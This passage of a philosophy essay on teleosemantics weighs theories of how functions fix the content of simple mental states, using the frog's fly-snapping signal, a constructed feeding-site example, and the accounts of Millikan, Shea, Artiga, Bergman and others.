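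Millikan has a similar explanation. She uses the term "unicept" for an inner structure whose function is to collect information about one thing each time a person encounters it. Fred has one unicept that responds to the name "Clemens" and to the sight of his neighbour, and another that responds to "Twain" and "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*". Both unicepts refer to the same man, but Fred reacts differently to the two names because he has not connected the two unicepts.

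These cases call for different explanations:

| Pair | Present or true in the same possible cases? | Same thing? | What could distinguish them in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sided and three-angled closed figures | yes | same figures, but sides are not angles | parts of its thoughts that it also uses for open figures |
| Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts | yes | no | how it combines a term with others |
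| Twain and Clemens | yes | yes | separate vehicles for the same man |

Deciding that a representation refers to rabbits rather than rabbit parts makes its reference more precise. Choosing between Twain and Clemens cannot make reference more precise under any theory, because they are the same man.

### Whether functions can give a state content

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), argue that functions cannot explain content at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

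1. A state with content represents its target in a certain way, or under a certain description.
2. Explanations by natural selection are extensional, so we can replace one description of the target with another that applies to the same things.
3. Functions that come from natural selection therefore cannot determine the description.
4. So these functions do not give a state content.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hutto and Myin quote Fodor's remark that Darwin cares about the number of flies you eat, "not what description you eat them under". On their view, the frog's state is directed at a fly but isn't true or false. They call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". They think content arises only with social practices, in which people hold themselves to standards beyond their own interests.

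Step 2 is too strong for properties that merely happen to occur together. Sober's toy selected balls for being small, not for being green, although all the small balls were green. The step is more plausible for sides and angles, and for Twain and Clemens. If avoiding Twain had helped someone's ancestors survive, avoiding Clemens would have helped them just as much.

In Hutto and Myin's example, the frog might represent a fly, a small moving black dot or food. These don't coincide in every possible case, because one can occur without another, so they aren't just different ways of thinking about one condition. Choosing between them means choosing when the frog's signal is true, which Millikan and Neander try to explain. Hutto and Myin add that even a principled choice would not show that we need content to explain the frog's behaviour.

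Mann and Pain think Hutto and Myin conflate the requirement that a state can be true or false with the requirement that it presents its object in a certain way. They argue that Millikan's theory meets the first requirement and doesn't have to meet the second.

Mann and Pain's argument about truth starts from the difference between a natural sign and a signal. The rings of a tree correspond to its age because of how trees grow, and like other natural signs they cannot be false. A bee's dance evolved together with the other bees' response to it, so there is a location it is supposed to match, and it can therefore be false. Mann and Pain think Dretske and Neander are more open to attack on this point than Millikan, because Dretske and Neander explain content by adding functions to natural correlations, whereas Millikan uses functions to explain the correspondence itself.

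Critics object that being supposed to match something useful is not the same as being true. Mann and Pain answer that most critics don't say what else truth requires. They add that Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about how the frog's eye and tongue work together and what each is for. Unless truth requires something more, the disagreement may be only about whether to use the word "true".

John Haugeland proposed such a requirement. He imagined birds that have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies in their habitat are yellow. Every normal bird also avoids harmless butterflies with red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that biology gives us no reason to say that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow. He thought the birds could make that mistake only if they had a commitment to how objects should behave, like the one people show when they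 check a colour in several ways. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might come from functions.

Millikan's theory also allows a more direct answer, that the state means the butterfly is poisonous, because avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors when it was poisonous. The whole species is then wrong about the striped ones. So a species can be systematically mistaken on her theory, but it doesn't follow that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow.

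Hutto and Myin could still say that explaining basic behaviour doesn't require truth. Commenting on their account, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson gave the example of a young bird that hears an adult's song and begins to practise it months later. The bird gradually corrects its own song to match what it heard, but never succeeds if it is deafened. Thomson thinks that the bird must have stored a representation of the song. Myin replies that the adult's song changed the young bird's brain, and that the resulting correspondence is enough to explain the learning. But to explain the learning, we also have to treat some of the bird's attempts as closer to the song than others. Once we add that the stored pattern has the function of guiding the bird towards that song, Myin's account seems to differ little from Thomson's.

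Mann and Pain use the example of Fred to address the requirement about presentation. If two unicepts can explain why he reacts differently, his beliefs don't need a second aspect of content. This answers step 1 well. Stalnaker's contents don't involve modes of presentation either, but a belief with such a content can still be false. The answer does less to settle which truth condition a state has. Mann and Pain count the frog's signal as true when the moving dot is a fly and false when it is a shadow, but this already assumes that the signal doesn't just mean "moving dot".

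Mann and Pain also acknowledge that someone can accept Millikan's theory of content without accepting unicepts. Her theory of content explains why both of Fred's unicepts refer to the same man, and his having two of them explains why he doesn't react to the newspaper as he does to the grocer. Millikan therefore claims to explain reference and truth conditions, and denies that modes of presentation are part of content.

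Neander, they report, does want to meet the requirement about presentation. Her theory starts from what the frog's eye is sensitive to, so it can distinguish small dark moving things from food. But these are different properties, so the distinction specifies more precisely what the signal refers to. If three-sidedness and three-angledness in closed figures are the same property, an eye that is sensitive to one is sensitive to the other, and the theory has no second way of presenting that property. Shea's theory leaves modes of presentation open, so one could add an account of them.

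## Narrowing the remaining contents or accepting several

Frogs get food by snapping at small dark moving things, so the frog's signal could plausibly mean several things, even after we set aside contrived contents like "a fly or a flying pig". It might mean that there is something small, dark and moving, a fly, food, or food that isn't poisonous. The state R at the feeding site raises the same problem. Suppose the food there is a wild berry, which is soft, sweet and nourishing. Millikan's theory excludes the shock and the blue disc, since neither helped to feed the agent once R was active. But R could still mean that there is a berry, something nourishing or something soft enough to eat. We can look for a further rule that picks one of these contents, or we can accept that R has several.

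### Combining the candidates

One rule avoids choosing among the candidates by combining them all into a single content. Artiga attributes a view of this kind to Nicholas Agar's *What Do Frogs Really Believe?* (1993). On this view, the frog's signal means something like "there is a small, dark, moving, nourishing, harmless fly". R would mean that there is a soft, sweet, nourishing berry, and probably also that a blue disc marks it, because the agent's ancestors would have walked past unmarked berries. The content would not include the shock, because the ancestors would have done better without it.

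Artiga objects that a theory must give each mental state a plausible content, not just a single one. In an example he borrows from Neander, a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday" would give each state exactly one content, but it would be hopeless. No scientist describes a dragonfly as representing a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito. A defender can reply that this content is far less bizarre than "today is Tuesday", because each of the listed properties helped dragonflies survive.

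That reply is fair, but the combined content has another drawback, since each added property gives the signal another way to be wrong. Suppose the content lists five properties, each is missing on five of every 100 occasions when the frog snaps, and no two are missing on the same occasion. The signal is then wrong 25 times out of 100. Some of those errors would involve pellets, and others would involve pale flies that still fed the frog.

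### The kind of thing that has all the properties

Martínez asks why the properties keep occurring together. He imagines a creature called Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most such things near him are peaches. Selection could favour the mechanism only because a property it detects, being orange and round, kept occurring with a useful one, being nutritious. The two kept occurring together because peaches produce more peaches.

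Martínez's procedure for finding the content is roughly this:

1. List the detectable and useful properties whose regular occurrence together allowed selection to favour the mechanism.
2. Find the process that kept them together.
3. Add all the other properties that this process keeps together with them.

The result is what the philosopher Richard Boyd calls a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that usually occur together because some underlying process maintains them. Boyd thinks that at least some natural kinds are such clusters. Democritus's state means that there is a peach, and it is wrong when an experimenter shows him a cardboard orange.

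If several processes keep the properties together, Martínez chooses the one that brings in the fewest other properties. Without this restriction, the content might include the planet's iron core if the whole Earth were one self-regulating system.

For a frog that eats only flies, the process is the reproduction of flies, so the signal means "fly". At the feeding site, the agent detects the disc, and only the builder's habits keep discs together with food. Berry bushes explain just why the food is both soft and nourishing. If the builder's habits count as the right sort of process, step 3 also includes the live floor. R then has a stranger meaning, something like "one of the builder's feeding stations", a kind of place that typically has a disc, food and a shock. Martínez could accept this, because a peach's DNA is also part of its kind although Democritus has no use for it, and a station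 with a dead floor could still belong to the kind.

Artiga makes two objections. The first is that the procedure doesn't exclude the light from the fly or the pattern on the retina, which also accompanied the frog's successes. Martínez does restrict his list to properties in the creature's environment, which seems to exclude the retinal pattern but less clearly excludes the light. The second is that animals can represent properties such as redness, which may not be a cluster of this kind. Martínez offers his procedure only as a sufficient condition for content, so he can leave redness to another account, though Artiga would prefer one account for both.

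Martínez also considers the worry that his procedure yields something other than content. He answers that to state a representation's content is to give a compressed explanation of why the representation exists. "Peach" does this well, because peaches made it useful to detect orange round things.

### The property that explains the others

Under Artiga's own rule, we first use Millikan's theory to list the properties that explain why the mechanism acting on the signal succeeds. The content is then whichever property on the list best explains why the others tend to occur with it. One important measure of "best" is how many of the others it explains.

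For a frog that eats only flies, the remaining candidates for what its signal means might be "fly", "small", "nourishing" and "not poisonous". Being a fly explains why something is small, nourishing and not poisonous. Being small explains none of the other properties, and neither does being nourishing, so the signal means "fly".

The rule also works for substances. When a hive gets too hot, honeybees fetch water, which cools the hive as it evaporates. Being H₂O explains why the stuff is liquid, evaporates and cools the hive, so the bee's state means "water". Biologists also describe the behaviour in terms of water.

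At the feeding site, being a berry explains why the food is soft, sweet and nourishing, so R means "berry". Here Artiga's rule does better than Martínez's, because it is limited to the candidates on Millikan's list, which doesn't include the shock.

Artiga's rule takes the content to be the property that explains the others, and he denies that this choice is ad hoc. He says that most naturalistic theories already base content on explanatory relations, and that his rule gives contents close to the ones scientists attribute. The property it selects also makes sense of several things an animal does, he argues. For example, the property of being a fly connects a toad's noticing moving shadows, catching small objects and digesting what it catches.

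This is a reasonable defence when the animal eats one kind of thing, but real dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and other insects. Being a mosquito doesn't explain why anything is an aphid, so no single property explains all the rest, and Artiga accepts a content like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper". He thinks "bug" would be a close enough approximation. But if the berries in the enclosure came from two unrelated species of bush and were equally good to eat, R would mean "a berry of the first species or a berry of the second", even though the species makes no difference to the agent. "Food" is a simpler content that covers both and explains why they matter to the agent.

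### The correlation that explains success

Shea starts from what he calls task functions, which are roughly outcomes that a system can produce in a range of circumstances and that have persisted because of evolution, learning or their contribution to the organism's survival. On his account, a representation's content is the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome. An explanation is direct if it doesn't have to include a further correlation.

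The agent's task at the feeding site is to get food. R correlates with several conditions there:

| R's correlation with | What else we must mention to explain how the agent gets food |
|---|---|
| Light from the disc | that the light comes from discs, and that discs mark food |
| Blue disc | that discs mark food |
| Shock | that live floors come with food |
| Food | nothing |

R therefore means "food", even if it follows discs more closely than it follows food. Shea adds a practical test. The agent should get more meals if we make R follow food more reliably, but not if we make it follow shocks more reliably without changing how well it follows food.

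If R also triggers the protective reflex, limiting injury is a second task, and R means both "food" and "shock", as it did on Millikan's theory.

The correlation between the frog's signal and flies helps explain how frogs get fed. The signal's correlation with small dark moving things explains this only if we add that such things are often flies. Shea excludes details like "not poisonous" from the signal's content because causal explanations don't normally list everything that might have gone wrong and didn't.

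Artiga doubts that ordinary standards of explanation can exclude so much. He is discussing Millikan's theory, but the doubt applies here too. Being nourishing and being small enough to catch both belong in good explanations of how an animal gets fed, and being harmless may belong in them as well. One might also object that what an explanation should mention depends on what we want to know. Shea replies that the causal relations behind an explanation exist whether or not anyone is interested in them, and that if they didn't, every other science would have the same problem. This is a good answer to the charge that the contents he assigns are subjective, but it doesn't give the frog's signal a single content.

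Shea doesn't think a theory of content should have to choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object" as the content of the frog's signal. On his theory, the signal is indeterminate between the two, and he sometimes just calls its content "flyish". The frog is so simple that we have no reason to expect it to distinguish them. He says we can describe the signal as carrying both contents, or as having one content that our words are too precise to express.

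### Why a frog's signal might have no single content

Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, was more sceptical that the frog's signal has a definite content. He noted that Fodor expected a good theory to give "fly", that Millikan was happy with "food" and that Neander defended "small black thing". He suspected that nobody had firm intuitions about what the signal represents because there was no fact to discover. In his view, a state has a definite content only if it belongs to a psychology about as complex as one with beliefs and desires.

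Some philosophers object that if a theory can't explain what simple signals mean, it can't explain human thought either. Papineau answered that although a frog's functions may well be easier to identify than ours, they need not be the sort that fix content.

Papineau later changed his mind. According to Shea, he now thinks that Neander's idea of a specific function, the effect that a part is responsible for by itself, can also give definite contents to states outside a system of beliefs and desires. Papineau's 2016 account gives an example from vision. One mechanism detects edges and passes its outputs to another, which builds representations of whole objects. The second mechanism treats those outputs in a way that suits edges, so they represent edges, even though no desire is involved.

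Bergman reports that Papineau now takes the frog's representation to have the content "flying insect", and asks why it isn't "non-poisonous flying insect". When a desire for water gets water into the body, another organ has the job of absorbing it, but no other part of the frog has the job of checking that an insect is safe to eat. Unless Papineau can answer this question, his earlier view of the frog seems easier to defend than his later one.

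Bergman develops the argument from disagreement, which is weak on its own because philosophers disagree about plenty of questions that have answers. Bergman's better point is that we expect content both to explain what an animal does, which favours "food", and to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours "small dark moving thing". Both expectations are reasonable, and nobody has found a neutral way to rank them.

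### Descriptions for a purpose

In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen imagines a frog that lived before anyone had made an airgun pellet, and a descendant that is the first of its line to encounter one. Their nervous systems are the same, and selection has had no time to act on the difference in their surroundings, so theories that rely on selection must give their signals the same content. Allen thinks the older frog's signal can't have been about pellets, which didn't exist yet. The descendant's signal therefore doesn't mean "food or pellet" either.

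But frogs have always had some inedible things to snap at. The real choice is between "food that sets off the signal" and "food or non-food that sets off the signal". The second just means "anything that sets off the signal", so the "or" adds nothing. The frog also can't use "or" to reason that something which is food or a pellet, but isn't food, must be a pellet. Allen doubts that any English phrase has exactly the content of a frog's signal, and he argues that we can't choose between rough translations without knowing what we want them for.

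Allen thinks a theory of content should be judged by how well the sciences that adopt it do. Chickens that see a hawk give an alarm call only if there are other chickens to hear it. Ethologists still translate the call as "avian predator present", without adding "and another chicken present". Allen wants philosophers to find out what such translations help ethologists explain. He adds that scientists have little comparable use for a translation of the frog's signal.

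Allen suggests that different theories of content may serve different explanations. If so, someone studying the agent's diet might say that R means "food", someone studying its eyes might say that it means "blue disc", and both could be right.

Daniel Dennett had gone further in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where people use it with quarter-balboas, which the machine can't tell from quarters. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in America but is correct in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about what the machine's state really means. He says the same about frogs, with natural selection in place of the machine's owners, and about people. On Papineau's 1998 view, by contrast, human beliefs can have definite contents.

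### Accepting several contents

Bergman thinks that the frog's signal really does have several contents, whatever anyone's purposes are. For a frog to succeed in the way that its ancestors did, there must be something small, dark and moving, and it must also be food. Each of these is a condition that the signal is supposed to meet. Having two contents is different from having one content that joins them with "and" or "or":

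| What sets off the signal | "Small dark moving thing and food" | "Small dark moving thing or food" | Two separate contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right on both |
| A pellet | wrong | right | right about the small dark moving thing, wrong about food |
| A pale fly, because of a fault in the eye | wrong | right | wrong about the small dark moving thing, right about food |

Only the last column tells us how the pellet differs from the pale fly.

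In 2021, Bergman defended this view by comparing the indeterminacy with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but we use the word "bald" without much trouble, and it is plainly false of someone with thick hair. Kripke's sceptic raises a much worse problem, because if nothing settles whether you meant "plus" or "quus", any future answer could be right. Bergman thinks the frog's signal is more like "bald". Its candidate contents form a short list, ordered from what the frog detects to what benefits it. A sentence that was indeterminate in the same way could still guide action, since a frog that understood it would know where to aim its tongue.

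Bergman later gave up most of this comparison and now thinks that vagueness is probably something else. Suppose "my mother is tall" has many precise contents, such as that she is at least 179.9, 180.0 or 180.1 centimetres tall. The list of contents has to start and stop somewhere, but "tall" has no such sharp limits. On Bergman's definition, the list itself can't be indeterminate either. A sentence that qualified for both the list {P, Q} and the list {Q, R} would qualify for P, Q and R, and so would have the list {P, Q, R}.

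He therefore proposes two tests for a theory that gives a state several contents. The first is whether those contents can still do what we expect of content, which is to:

- set a standard that the state can fail to meet;
- make sense of the behaviour the state leads to; and
- pick out something that the state indicates.

The second test is whether the theory accounts for the contents that people actually attribute.

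Bergman argues that the frog's signal passes the first test. A frog that snaps at a pellet meets one standard and fails another. "Food" makes better sense of the snapping, while the signal more reliably indicates "small dark moving thing". The signal would fail the test if its contents were "insect" and "not an insect", because it couldn't indicate both and no behaviour could suit both.

A critic can object that truth is normally all or nothing, so a signal can't be true in one respect and false in another. Bergman replies that being correct may not be the same as being true, especially for states that are nothing like sentences. He admits that he would then have to explain what we are doing when we call a representation true.

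The second test is harder to pass. If the signal has several contents, that would explain why philosophers have noticed different ones, but scientists should then attribute several too, and they usually attribute one. Bergman's answer borrows from Egan, who treats content as a gloss that is useful to the scientist. Bergman suggests that naming one content is shorthand for the whole list, and that which one we name depends on what we are explaining. His simple version of the theory also treats the frog's signal as representing the image on its retina, among other things, which hardly anyone accepts. He leaves open whether to tolerate this or adopt a stricter theory.

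### Whether the indeterminacy spreads to human thought

Artiga warns that if we accept several contents for simple signals, we may have to accept them for many unconscious states in the human brain, which would fit badly with cognitive science. The worry is greater for beliefs, since a belief that there is a fly in the soup doesn't seem to be equally about small dark moving things.

Shea's work on the sense of number suggests why more complex systems might have more definite contents. Animals and people have an inner estimate of how many things are in a collection. In any one situation, the estimate may also correlate with the total amount of stuff or its total surface area. But if the system has guided choices between many different sorts of collection, only tracking number explains its success across all of them. A simpler animal that used such a system only to follow the larger shoal of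 fish might just represent the number of fish.

Bergman's argument about beliefs has two parts. The first, adapted from Dretske's appeal to learning, concerns what produces a state. A frog might swallow some pellets, find them unpleasant, and learn to ignore dark specks that come just after the pop of an airgun. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would have learned to miss things it used to detect correctly. It makes more sense to say that the signal was about food, or flies, and that the frog got better at finding them. This isn't conclusive because, as Schulte pointed out to Bergman, the signal's content might instead have changed as the frog learned.

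The second part concerns what a state is used for. The frog's signal leads to one kind of action, so its content may seem to include everything that action needs. A belief can lead to many kinds of action. If you believe there is a fly in the soup, you may send the soup back or warn a friend. These actions need different conditions, but they all normally depend on there being a fly in the soup. This account resembles success semantics, which Papineau defended in 1998, but Bergman thinks it is too strict to require that true beliefs guarantee success.

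We can also see the effect of combining concepts by trying out the frog's candidate contents on a person's concept of a fly:

| Thought | If "fly" means "small dark moving thing" | If "fly" means "food that is safe for frogs" |
|---|---|---|
| That fly is lying dead on the windowsill | can't be true | can be true |
| That fly would poison a frog | can be true | can't be true |
| That black bead swinging on a thread is not a fly | can't be true | can be true |

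All three thoughts can be true, and people have no trouble thinking them. Each reading makes at least one of the thoughts impossible, so neither reading can be what the concept means in all three. The frog has no similar thoughts that could rule out either reading.

Combination doesn't guarantee a single content, however. The problem of rabbits and rabbit parts showed that we can sometimes keep a strange interpretation of one word by reinterpreting the others. Shea describes a similar case in a brain circuit for judging coloured moving dots. One state might mean that most of the dots are red, or that red predominates in the overall density of colour. A second state might mean that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots, or on the density of colour. That gives four combinations, but only the two in which the readings match make good sense of the circuit's choices. Ten such states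 would give 1,024 combinations, and still only two would match throughout. So combination stops the number of acceptable readings from multiplying, but it can leave more than one reading of the whole system.

Bergman also discusses a problem raised by Martínez. Nobody could have got a meal by acting on the belief that there was food inside an erupting volcano. Rules that assign the same contents to all the beliefs that helped our ancestors may therefore assign different contents to this one, just as "plus" and "quus" agree on small numbers but differ on larger ones. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can choose between the rules but leaves the defence for another occasion, so his case for definite human thoughts is incomplete. It still gives us a reason to expect more definite contents in people than in frogs, and so to resist Dennett's view that the two are in the same position.

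### When it matters which content is right

How often two contents differ in accuracy doesn't measure how much the choice between them matters. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, at 90 edible flies, seven edible beetles and three pellets. "Fly" is right 90 times and "frog food" 97 times, so they differ on the seven beetles. In the enclosure, "food" and "shock" never differ in accuracy, yet whether the agent is looking for food or for a shock matters much more than whether the frog's content is "fly" or "frog food".

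The two cases differ in what would happen if the conditions separated. The frog gets a meal from a beetle whichever content we choose, and either way we expect it to snap at the next beetle, so we would learn little by settling the question. But wherever food and shock occur apart, a visit that counts as a success on one reading is a failure on the other, and we would expect opposite behaviour afterwards depending on the reading. Whether the visit was good for the agent may even depend on which reading we choose.

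The frog's candidate contents "food" and "small dark moving thing" also differ in an important way. They differ on only three snaps in this example, but a frog surrounded by pellets would starve even though its signal would be right every time on the second reading. Bergman can accept both contents because the first explains why snapping usually gets the frog fed and the second explains why the frog snaps at pellets.

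If R only makes the agent approach, "food" explains the behaviour and "shock" doesn't, because the shock gives the agent no reason to approach. A theory that keeps "shock" as a content for approach therefore fails Bergman's first test, and we should look for a better theory before accepting both contents. If R also triggers the protective reflex, we can accept both, because each explains a different behaviour.
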